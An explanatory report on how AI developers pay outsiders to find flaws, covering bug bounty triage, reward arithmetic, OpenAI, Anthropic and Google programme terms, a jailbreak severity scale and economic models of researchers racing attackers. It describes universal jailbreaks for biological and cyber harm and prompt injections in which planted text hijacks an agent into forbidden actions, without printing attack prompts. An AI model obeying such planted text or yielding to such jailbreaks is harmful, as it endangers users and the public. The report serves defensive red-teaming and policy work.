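# Bug bounties and paid outside review of AI systems: payment design, bounty size and reviewer effort

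## How a bug bounty turns a flaw into a payment

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in an organisation's systems. Some run for years and others for a few weeks. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, pioneered the practice in 1995. Organisations including Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run bounties, according to Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*. The people who look for flaws are called bug hunters, white-hat hackers or security researchers. Some hunt full time, some have jobs at other companies and some are academics. Google paid 632 bug hunters from 68 countries in 2023, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.

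In the last few years, AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have adopted bug bounties from ordinary software, which is also the source of most of what economists have measured about them. AI developers can also hire outside testers under a red-team contract, which pays for time or a defined piece of testing, regardless of what the testers find.

### From submission to payment

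A researcher might find that changing one number in an online shop's web address opens another customer's invoice. The researcher writes a report with the steps, screenshots and an explanation of what an attacker could do, then submits it, often through a bounty platform. This is a company that hosts programmes for many organisations and supplies the forms, the payment system and, for clients who want it, a first reading of the reports. The two largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, had about 3,300 programmes between them when Akgul and colleagues counted. Google runs its own programme.

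The next step is triage, which means reading, reproducing and rating incoming reports. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives typical times for each stage. An analyst from the platform or the developer checks within about two to four business days whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it falls within the programme's scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for. If the analyst cannot reproduce the flaw, the researcher has to supply more detail. The developer's own team then confirms the impact, about four to ten days later.

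Payment depends largely on the severity of the flaw. GitLab, a company that hosts software code, tells staff in its handbook page *HackerOne Process* to calculate a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10, before they pass the report to engineers with a due date. Many programmes publish a table of rewards by severity and type. Wang and colleagues note that the figures in Google's table are maximums, and that reviewers adjust the award for the quality of the report and how hard the flaw would be to exploit.

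The analyst also looks for earlier reports of the same flaw. A valid report of a flaw that someone else reported first is a duplicate, and it usually earns nothing. Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes some judgement. If another researcher reported last week that a similar trick exposes delivery addresses, and both leaks come from one missing permission check, a single repair will fix both. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a programme may then mark the later report as a duplicate. Google's reviewers likewise merge bugs that they trace to one underlying problem.

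If the invoice report passes all this, HackerOne's guide puts payment about two weeks after submission. But the guide also describes payment as typically following the repair, so the wait can be much longer. After engineers fix the flaw, the researcher may test the fix. Either side can then ask to publish the report, which needs the programme's approval. HackerOne also keeps a reputation score for researchers. It adds seven points for a resolved report, and subtracts five for a report with no reproducible flaw and ten for spam. The score probably does little to deter careless reporting, since the 159 researchers Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated reputation among their least important motives.

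Most reports earn no money. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) analysed more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021, which concerned conventional software security. Programmes that offered cash paid for 18.5% of the submissions they received. The top 100 of the platform's 31,754 researchers earned 44% of the rewards.

### Who may search, and on what terms

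A public programme accepts reports from anyone, while a private one admits only the researchers it invites. Private programmes made up 92% of those in the Bugcrowd data, but public programmes drew about half of the submissions. The odds that a given report described a new flaw were 1.8 times higher in private programmes. Part of that gap must come from selection, because organisations invite people with a record. Researchers arriving at private programmes had earned about $27,900 on average, against about $1,500 for those arriving at public ones. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* advises every client to start private, because opening a programme to the public can bring in five to ten times as many reports to read.

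Some private programmes for AI models add a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) runs a standing private bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a question that its developer has tried to make it refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of such questions. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign the agreement. In an earlier round, the agreement covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Such broad secrecy has an obvious motive when the subject is biological weapons, but it also means that outsiders learn little about how many people looked for jailbreaks or how hard they tried. Ordinary software bounties tend to require less secrecy. For example, the policy for OpenAI's security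 bounty on Bugcrowd requires confidentiality until OpenAI's team authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

Researchers need legal protection too. Someone who probes a computer system with good intentions may still break the law, and HackerOne regards many anti-hacking statutes as outdated and overly broad. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop a company from suing, so programmes publish a "safe harbour", a statement that the organisation authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it.

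Researchers can test a model without breaking into anything, by seeking answers that the terms of service forbid. Safe harbours written for software do not clearly cover this kind of testing. HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it promises not to take legal action against the researcher, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The safe harbour covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls.

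Research that a bug bounty policy protects may still earn no payment. OpenAI's Bugcrowd policy, for example, extends safe harbour to people who study how its models misbehave, but such findings earn no bounty there.

### How flaws in AI models differ from software bugs

OpenAI's stated reason is that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Many flaws in AI products can be fixed directly. If a chatbot's website shows one customer another's conversations, an engineer can find the faulty code and correct it. Flaws in the model's behaviour are harder to fix this way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines an AI flaw broadly enough to include them, as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

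Such flaws may appear only some of the time, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. The same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The shop's invoice leak works whenever anyone tries it, but an analyst who runs a prompt once and sees nothing has learned little. If a prompt works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026 covers prompt injections, in which text planted by an attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent, but accepts them only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. This rule saves the analysts a great deal of work, but it also means the programme won't pay for an attack that works one time in ten, even though a patient attacker could repeat it until it succeeded.

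Reproducing a flaw in an AI system takes more information than reproducing one in a web page. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

Many different prompts can also share one cause. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. This makes it harder to identify duplicate bounty reports. In software, two reports are duplicates if one repair fixes both. Two rewordings of a jailbreak may exploit the same weakness, but if no repair exists, the developer cannot apply that test and has to judge whether the second researcher found anything new. The same weakness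 may also affect several companies' models, and the finder then has to report it to each company separately.

Often no single patch removes the flaw. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever the user types as data and never as an instruction. A language model has no such division, because it receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, from which it predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark outside text as untrusted or add detectors. These measures lower the chance of a successful attack, but David C doubts that any of them will ever remove the flaw completely.

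A developer that pays for each jailbreak could keep paying for variants of one weakness that it cannot remove. OpenAI's safety bounty mostly excludes jailbreaks, but may accept other flaws, case by case, if the report points to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". For the most dangerous subjects, OpenAI runs private campaigns with a higher bar. In the GPT-5.5 round, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions in a fixed biological safety set, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering the moderation system. This requirement gives the bounty a countable target again, but makes it hard to reach.

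### What an hour of searching pays

Difficulty matters because a researcher on a bounty works unpaid until something turns up. Zrahia and colleagues treat the number of paid reports as the number of valid reports multiplied by the chance of winning with a valid one. Add the chance of finding a flaw in the first place, and the price, and the result is the calculation that faces anyone deciding whether to spend a week on a programme:

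expected pay = chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × bounty

Dividing expected pay by the hours spent gives an hourly rate. For example, a researcher might have a 10% chance of finding a qualifying flaw in 40 hours and a 50% chance of being the first to report it, with a bounty of $35,000. The expected pay is 0.10 × 0.50 × $35,000 = $1,750, or about $44 an hour. If the chance of finding a flaw falls to 2%, perhaps because others have already reported the easy ones, expected pay drops to $350, or about $9 an hour. The developer would have to offer $175,000 to bring it back to $1,750.

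Average pay doesn't show how long a researcher may wait for a payment. In the first case, the researcher has a 5% chance of being paid for any given week of searching, or about one payment every 20 weeks. In the second case, it is about one payment every 100 weeks, or roughly two working years. Raising the bounty to $175,000 restores the average but doesn't shorten the wait, so a researcher with rent to pay might still decline. A larger bounty can also attract competitors. If doubling the original bounty to $70,000 drew in enough of them to cut the chance of being first from 50% to 25%, expected pay would stay at $1,750.

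No researcher knows these probabilities in advance. Wang and colleagues stress the role of luck and the uncertainty over whether there is a bug to find. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, scope was the factor that most distinguished one programme from another, and researchers used it to judge their chances of finding something. They also valued what they learned almost as much as the money, which may keep some of them searching even when, by the formula, the pay is too low to justify the effort.

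### Searching and checking

The formula covers only the researcher's effort in searching for flaws. A bounty also depends on the developer's effort in triaging reports, and either can decline without the other. At Google, most reports don't lead to a bug, but an engineer has to evaluate each one. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, describes triage as highly resource-intensive, and it may become more so as AI-written reports multiply.

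A programme with an overworked triage team may lose good researchers even if it pays fairly and its systems still have flaws to find. The researchers whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed complained most about communication, including slow or missing replies and disputes over how a programme had graded a flaw. A fall in valid findings can therefore mean that fewer people are looking, that fewer flaws remain, or that reports are piling up unread.

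There are three main views on how to keep skilled people searching for flaws. One is that researchers go where the expected pay is best, so a developer that wants more of their effort should raise its bounties. Others expect any fixed group working on an unchanging system to stop finding new flaws eventually, and would bring in new people and new things to test. Supporters of red-team contracts would pay testers for their time, so that their pay doesn't depend on finding a flaw.

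## What AI developers pay for and on what terms

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one bounty for ordinary security bugs and another for the most dangerous jailbreaks. The security bounties are open to the public and pay mainly according to a flaw's severity. The jailbreak bounties are open only to approved applicants and offer a large reward for one hard task. Some developers also pay for flaws that fall between these two categories, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent.

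### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws in the software around its models, such as a bug that lets one user into another's account. OpenAI offered between $200 and $20,000 when it opened the programme in 2023, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025).

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards below that maximum. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of $30,000. The base for an "exceptional" critical flaw stayed at up to $100,000, and the $172,000 comes from bonuses that multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes a researcher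 who finds an exceptional flaw in a recent feature (a multiplier of 1.30) and writes a high-quality report (1.15). The total implies a further 1.15 for belonging to one of the tiers of OpenAI's loyalty scheme:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that that sum is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it. In OpenAI's other example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new amount is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who reported the same flaw in an older feature, with a good proof but no loyalty bonus, would get $34,500, still more than five times the old reward.

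The bonuses favour new features, regular contributors and reports that save OpenAI's engineers work. A reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could exploit it, which helps engineers fix it. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If researchers come to expect such top-ups, they have less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher bounty.

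The Safety Bug Bounty, open since March 2026, pays much less. Its maximum is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI decides the amount. Qualifying flaws include planted text that hijacks a user's agent, agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade an account ban. Researchers must demonstrate the problem and propose a remedy because OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

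OpenAI's staff can move a report between the safety and security bounty programmes. A flaw that lets a user reach data beyond their permissions belongs in the security programme, where a critical finding can earn at least four times the safety programme's maximum. A leak caused by a hijacked agent could fit either programme, so the classification may matter to the finder as much as the severity rating.

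OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only through its private campaigns, mainly the bio bounty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. In April 2026 OpenAI cut the test to five biology questions and kept the $25,000 prize, but dropped the $10,000 prize, leaving only "smaller awards" at its discretion. Three months later it made the bounty a standing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new reward covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and only GPT-5.6 after that.

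### Anthropic's rising price for a narrower target

Anthropic's maximum payment for a universal jailbreak has risen from $15,000 to $35,000 in two years, but the task has changed each time. In August 2024 Anthropic sought jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The researchers it invited tested safeguards that it had not yet released. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks related to the same four kinds of weapon, but not cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2025). The program covered a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop its Claude models from giving out information about such weapons.

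The current terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), cover biological threats only. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live filters. It pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The subject and the defences both changed between rounds, so the three maximums don't show how much more Anthropic would now pay for the same discovery.

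Anthropic has a public bounty for flaws in its software, which replaced its earlier disclosure programme. Under the rules published on HackerOne, which date from May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce, so a hasty report with missing steps can lose to a slower one. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty. The rules set only two fixed sums, $100 for a report that leads Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation and $100 for a flaw that a third party fixes.

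Two of Anthropic's rules could disappoint a researcher who has found a real flaw. The company is working on a broad repair for flaws that let commands get past the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent. It still welcomes reports of new ones but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the repair will cover them. It also treats products in preview or beta as "non-core" for the first month after release. OpenAI, by contrast, now pays a premium for flaws in recent features.

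### A severity scale without a price

Anthropic redeployed its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, after suspending it over a jailbreak. It also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that make the model help with cyberattacks. Anthropic invites researchers to submit these "for our review", but its announcement mentions no payment, so researchers can't count on a reward. Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, calls the programme a bug bounty in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026), but gives no amounts.

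Anthropic published a draft severity framework at the same time. It is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026), so that companies and governments can describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the technique works.
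- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

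Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0. The level also depends on the date. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, would have rated higher in December 2021, when, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate CJS-0 today because ordinary scanners detect it.

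The announcement doesn't tie any level to a sum of money, and the scale would be an odd basis for setting payments. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This scoring makes sense as a measure of danger, because more attackers can use a public technique. But a bounty that paid by level could pay more for a prompt copied from social media than for an equally powerful one that took a researcher three months to find. To reward effort, Anthropic would have to adjust payments separately, for example by requiring novelty, as its biology bounty does.

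### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's AI bounty pays mainly for attacks that affect someone other than the attacker. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the terms and puts the maximum reward at $20,000. The top priorities are "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI system do something harmful, and leaks of sensitive personal data. Other categories include theft of a complete model, planted text that influences another user's AI system, and attacks that deny other users service. The reward depends on the type of flaw and the importance of the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research tool. Google won't pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content, or for hallucinations, in which a model makes things up.

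Microsoft and Meta differ more in how they grade flaws than in what they try to protect. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI systems, while Meta lists factors that reduce a payment, such as limited internal access. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. The institute listed no comparable programme at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

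The main terms compare as follows.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | How it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Software flaws | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Range by severity, multiplied by bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, proprietary information, account controls | $7,500 | OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI bio | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Full reward for completing the task, discretionary awards for part of it |
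| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $35,000 | Sliding scale for each novel jailbreak |
| Anthropic security | Software flaws | No maximum in the rules | First reproducible report, one bounty per cause |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None in the announcement | Review and a severity level |
| Google AI | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | Type of flaw and importance of product |

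### How the payment rules change the gamble

Researchers choosing between the two biology bounties need to compare the payment terms as well as the $50,000 and $35,000 prizes. OpenAI's earlier rounds paid the full prize only to the first person to succeed. A later researcher with a different jailbreak could receive only a discretionary award, although OpenAI would presumably want to know about both jailbreaks. Anthropic pays for each novel jailbreak, so a second technique can still earn money. OpenAI's July 2026 terms offer $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and don't repeat the first-only condition. If it still applies, the larger prize may be worth less to a researcher who expects strong competition.

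Neither company promises to pay everyone who finds the same flaw. Paying only the first person to report a flaw encourages researchers to report quickly and saves the developer from paying twice for the same information.

The rules also differ on incomplete success. OpenAI's standard is hard to meet because one prompt has to work on every question. If a technique gets an answer 80% of the time and each question is an independent trial, it would succeed on all five questions in a single run about 33% of the time, and on all ten about 11% of the time. The results are probably correlated, since a technique that defeats the safeguards on one biology question is likely to help with the next. Even so, a jailbreak that would be very useful to an attacker could fail the test.

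Partial credit gives researchers a reason to report an incomplete jailbreak instead of keeping it while they look for the missing piece. OpenAI's 2025 round offered this credit as a stated second prize of $10,000. A public challenge Anthropic ran that February also rewarded partial success. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic's current sliding scale adjusts the reward for detail and accuracy, but it is meant for universal jailbreaks, and one that works on only a single question may earn nothing.

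Developers' discretion over rewards makes the expected pay harder to calculate. Anthropic grades answers with an internal rubric and decides alone whether they reveal enough harmful information. A researcher who reads "up to $35,000" can't tell whether a typical success would earn $30,000 or $5,000. OpenAI's security bounty is more predictable because OpenAI publishes ranges and bonuses, but it can still change a flaw's priority and reward according to its likelihood or impact. It promises a detailed explanation if it downgrades a report. Some discretion is useful because a developer may want to pay for a flaw that no published category covers. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid. This would help researchers judge their chances while leaving developers free to decide unusual cases.

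Developers advertise no reward for some serious findings. Neither standing biology bounty covers a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, though Anthropic's earlier rounds did. Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks by email, and OpenAI has a form for reporting problems with its models' behaviour, but neither company promises payment for these reports.

### Policies across 264 companies

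The large developers are unusual in having such detailed terms. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, chosen from lists in nine AI-related categories published by Gartner, a technology research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the files in which websites publish their security contacts, and found no public channel for reporting a flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty that paid money, and another 16% had a formal policy for receiving reports but offered no reward.

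Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided those policies into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also used archived pages to trace how the policies had changed since 2018.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies, mostly model developers, say which AI reports they want and often which ones they don't. The 115 "silent" companies, typically makers of AI applications, accept reports but have no specific rules for AI flaws. The remaining 103 "restrictive" companies reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Most of these have no channel, which could reflect a young company's priorities as much as a considered view about AI flaws.

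Companies whose policies mention AI flaws mostly accept reports of those that resemble conventional security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection. Only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted hallucinations. With so few policies, a handful of revisions could change these proportions considerably. The data also end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty. But the pattern fits the current terms of OpenAI and Google, which both pay for reports of hijacked agents and exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public programmes.

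The study found little sign that companies systematically undervalue the AI flaws they accept. Of the 33 bounties that published prices for these flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other software. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a conventional one. For many researchers, whether a flaw is in scope will therefore matter more than the price. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents involving companies in the sample, and found that most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. Company policies concentrate on technical flaws, so researchers are least likely to earn a bounty for the problems that most often reach the public.

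### The dispute over jailbreaks and unreliable attacks

Piao and colleagues found eight companies that excluded AI flaws on the grounds that they had no demonstrable impact on security. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and four accepted the risk as low. Only two gave OpenAI's best-known reason for excluding jailbreaks, that no one can fix them directly.

Google combines two of these arguments, saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first argument is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, but much weaker when the answer helps them make a weapon that could harm other people. Alonso argues that jailbreaks matter because they let an attacker get help from a powerful model, and notes that OpenAI's general bounty for ChatGPT still excludes jailbreaks.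 The post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that developers need not pay for every policy violation, but that all of them should pay when a model gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for part of this through their biology bounties. They and the critics still disagree, largely about how far to extend such payments and to whom. The post's author wants more public programmes and easier entry to private ones, and suggests using language models to grade submissions so that the extra reports don't overwhelm staff. Wider scope would give more people a reason to report dangerous jailbreaks, but developers would have to judge many more reports, including numerous variants of the same technique. A bounty limited to certain serious harms, with a test for each, as in the biology programmes, seems easier to manage than one covering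 all forbidden output.

Programmes with different purposes also treat jailbreaks that are hard to fix differently. For its safety bounty, OpenAI asks for a clear remedy, because the programme's stated goal is to pay for fixes. Under Anthropic's severity framework, the lack of any near-term remedy is a reason to rate a jailbreak as more serious. A bounty that pays only for fixable flaws may therefore miss information that a developer needs when deciding whether to restrict a model or delay its release.

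The Effective Altruism Forum post calls OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold "far too high of a burden", because a flaw can do great damage even if it works only once. Its example is a terrorist group that needs a single successful jailbreak. OpenAI applies the threshold to prompt injections and excludes jailbreaks from the programme, so the argument doesn't quite fit this rule, though it is a good argument for accepting unreliable jailbreaks in a biology bounty. The post also quotes programme rules under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. It is unclear how OpenAI reconciles this exception with the 50% threshold.

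The objection still applies to prompt injections, because an attacker can try the same text on many people. If 10,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 1,000 of them. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches only 100 agents hijacks about 60. Under OpenAI's threshold, the second attack would qualify and the first would not, unless the exception for high-impact flaws applied.

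The case for a threshold is that unreliable attacks take longer to check. An analyst who wants at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed once needs five attempts if it works half the time, and 29 if it works one time in ten. Ten attempts can be too few to check the threshold itself. An attack that works half the time has only about a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten, so the analyst could reject a report that met the rule. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of attempts.

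A developer could ask researchers for logs of repeated trials and base payment on the measured success rate and the number of people an attacker could reach. This would shift some of the checking to researchers, who already work without a guarantee of payment. It would also give them a reason to report an unreliable attack before someone else makes it reliable.

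## The case for raising the price of a flaw

The idea that people will report flaws for a price began as a way to measure security. In the early 2000s, buyers could not easily tell whether software was secure, so developers had little reason to spend money on security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed comparing products by their "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could discover and exploit a flaw. A developer can estimate this by offering a reward for every new flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. If nobody will deliver another flaw for $20,000, breaking the product probably costs about that much or more. Schechter's *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) treats the market price of finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect as a measure of quality in general.

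The reward also competes with what criminals pay. Someone who finds a flaw earns more by reporting it for $20,000 than by selling it to one criminal for $15,000. If the finder instead sells it to several buyers at a lower price, any of them can report it for the reward and make a profit, provided the developer accepts anonymous reports.

An unclaimed reward can make a product seem more expensive to break than it is. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that someone else will claim a $20,000 reward first would search only if searching cost less than $10,000. The reward could therefore go unclaimed even if the product costs only $12,000 to break.

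AI researchers now publish similar estimates for jailbreaks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000.

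The price of a flaw in a single model can vary with the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) estimates that jailbreaking models takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for some kinds of request. A developer that wanted to use price as a measure would need to set a separate reward for each serious harm and revise the rewards with each model.

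### A reward that rises until someone reports

A developer that offers a fixed reward of $20,000 may pay it for many flaws that researchers would have reported for $500. Schechter proposed starting low and raising the reward over time. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) analysed this scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers. The reward starts at R0 and rises until someone submits a valid report, then returns to R0. In Ozment's example, R0 is $100 and the reward grows by $1 an hour, so it reaches $436 after 14 days without a report. Minor flaws earn a fraction of the current reward.

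The developer can forecast the cost. Because the reward resets after each report, all the increases together cannot exceed the rate of increase multiplied by the length of the programme. The most the developer can pay is therefore:

maximum cost = rate of increase × duration + number of flaws × R0

At $24 a day, a year in which researchers reported 30 flaws would cost at most $8,760 + $3,000 = $11,760.

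A researcher who has already found a flaw can earn more by waiting, but another researcher may report it first. Suppose the reward, R, grows by $24 a day and there is a 5% chance each day that someone else reports the flaw. Waiting one more day pays only if 0.95 × (R + $24) is greater than R, which is true until R reaches $456. If the daily risk is 10%, the researcher should report at $216. A report of some other flaw would also reset the reward, which is another reason not to wait. Schechter applies the same reasoning to the search for flaws. The person who can find a flaw at the lowest cost can't hold out for more than it would cost the next person to find it, because at that price the next person would look for it too.

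This argument assumes that researchers tend to find the same flaws. Ozment notes that if each researcher draws flaws at random from a large stock, nobody needs to fear being beaten to one, and a rising reward may be of little use. Researchers could also agree to hold back reports until the price rises, so Ozment would keep the number of researchers secret. If a researcher holds back a flaw for three weeks, attackers can still use it during that time. OpenAI and Anthropic post their prices instead, which avoids most of the incentive to delay.

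Ozment makes another argument for generous rewards that also applies to posted prices. Learning an unfamiliar product takes time, but a researcher only has to do it once. High initial rewards can attract people who will later find flaws with less effort because they already know the system.

### The race between researchers and attackers

Schechter and Ozment consider finders who might sell to either side. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) assumes that researchers and attackers never switch sides, and studies which of them finds a flaw first.

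The developer first chooses a release date and commits to one bounty for severe flaws and another for minor ones. Researchers and attackers see these choices, then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Attackers look only for severe flaws, because minor ones are worth little to them. Whoever finds a severe flaw first gets the whole reward. A researcher collects the bounty, while an attacker exploits the flaw, which alerts the developer and leads to a repair.

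The race for a severe flaw needs these symbols, some of them simplified from the original:

- n and m are the numbers of expert researchers and attackers.
- K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the released product.
- p is the bounty, and r is the value to the researcher of the reputation that comes with it.
- W is what an attacker expects to gain by finding the flaw first, and L is what the developer then loses.
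- a is each researcher's effort, and b is each attacker's.
- c and d set how costly effort is for researchers and attackers.

Each researcher chooses a to maximise expected reward minus the cost of effort:

K × P × (r + p) − c × a² / 2

P is the researcher's chance of being first if there is a flaw to find. It equals 1/(n + m) when everyone searches equally hard, and it rises when the researcher works harder than the average rival:

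P = (1 + own effort − rivals' average effort) / (n + m)

An extra unit of effort adds K(r + p)/(n + m) to the expected reward and costs c × a. The researcher does best where the two are equal, and the attacker's calculation has the same form:

a = K(r + p) / [c(n + m)]

b = KW / [d(n + m)]

The bounty p affects the researcher's effort but not the attacker's. When the developer raises it, attackers search as hard as before but lose more often because researchers search harder. In an invented example, there are two researchers and two attackers, with K = 0.6, c = d = 2, and a reward of 4 units for either side. Each participant's effort is 0.3, and attackers win half the races. If the developer raises the bounty until r + p is 8, each researcher's effort doubles to 0.6 and the attackers' combined share falls to 40%.

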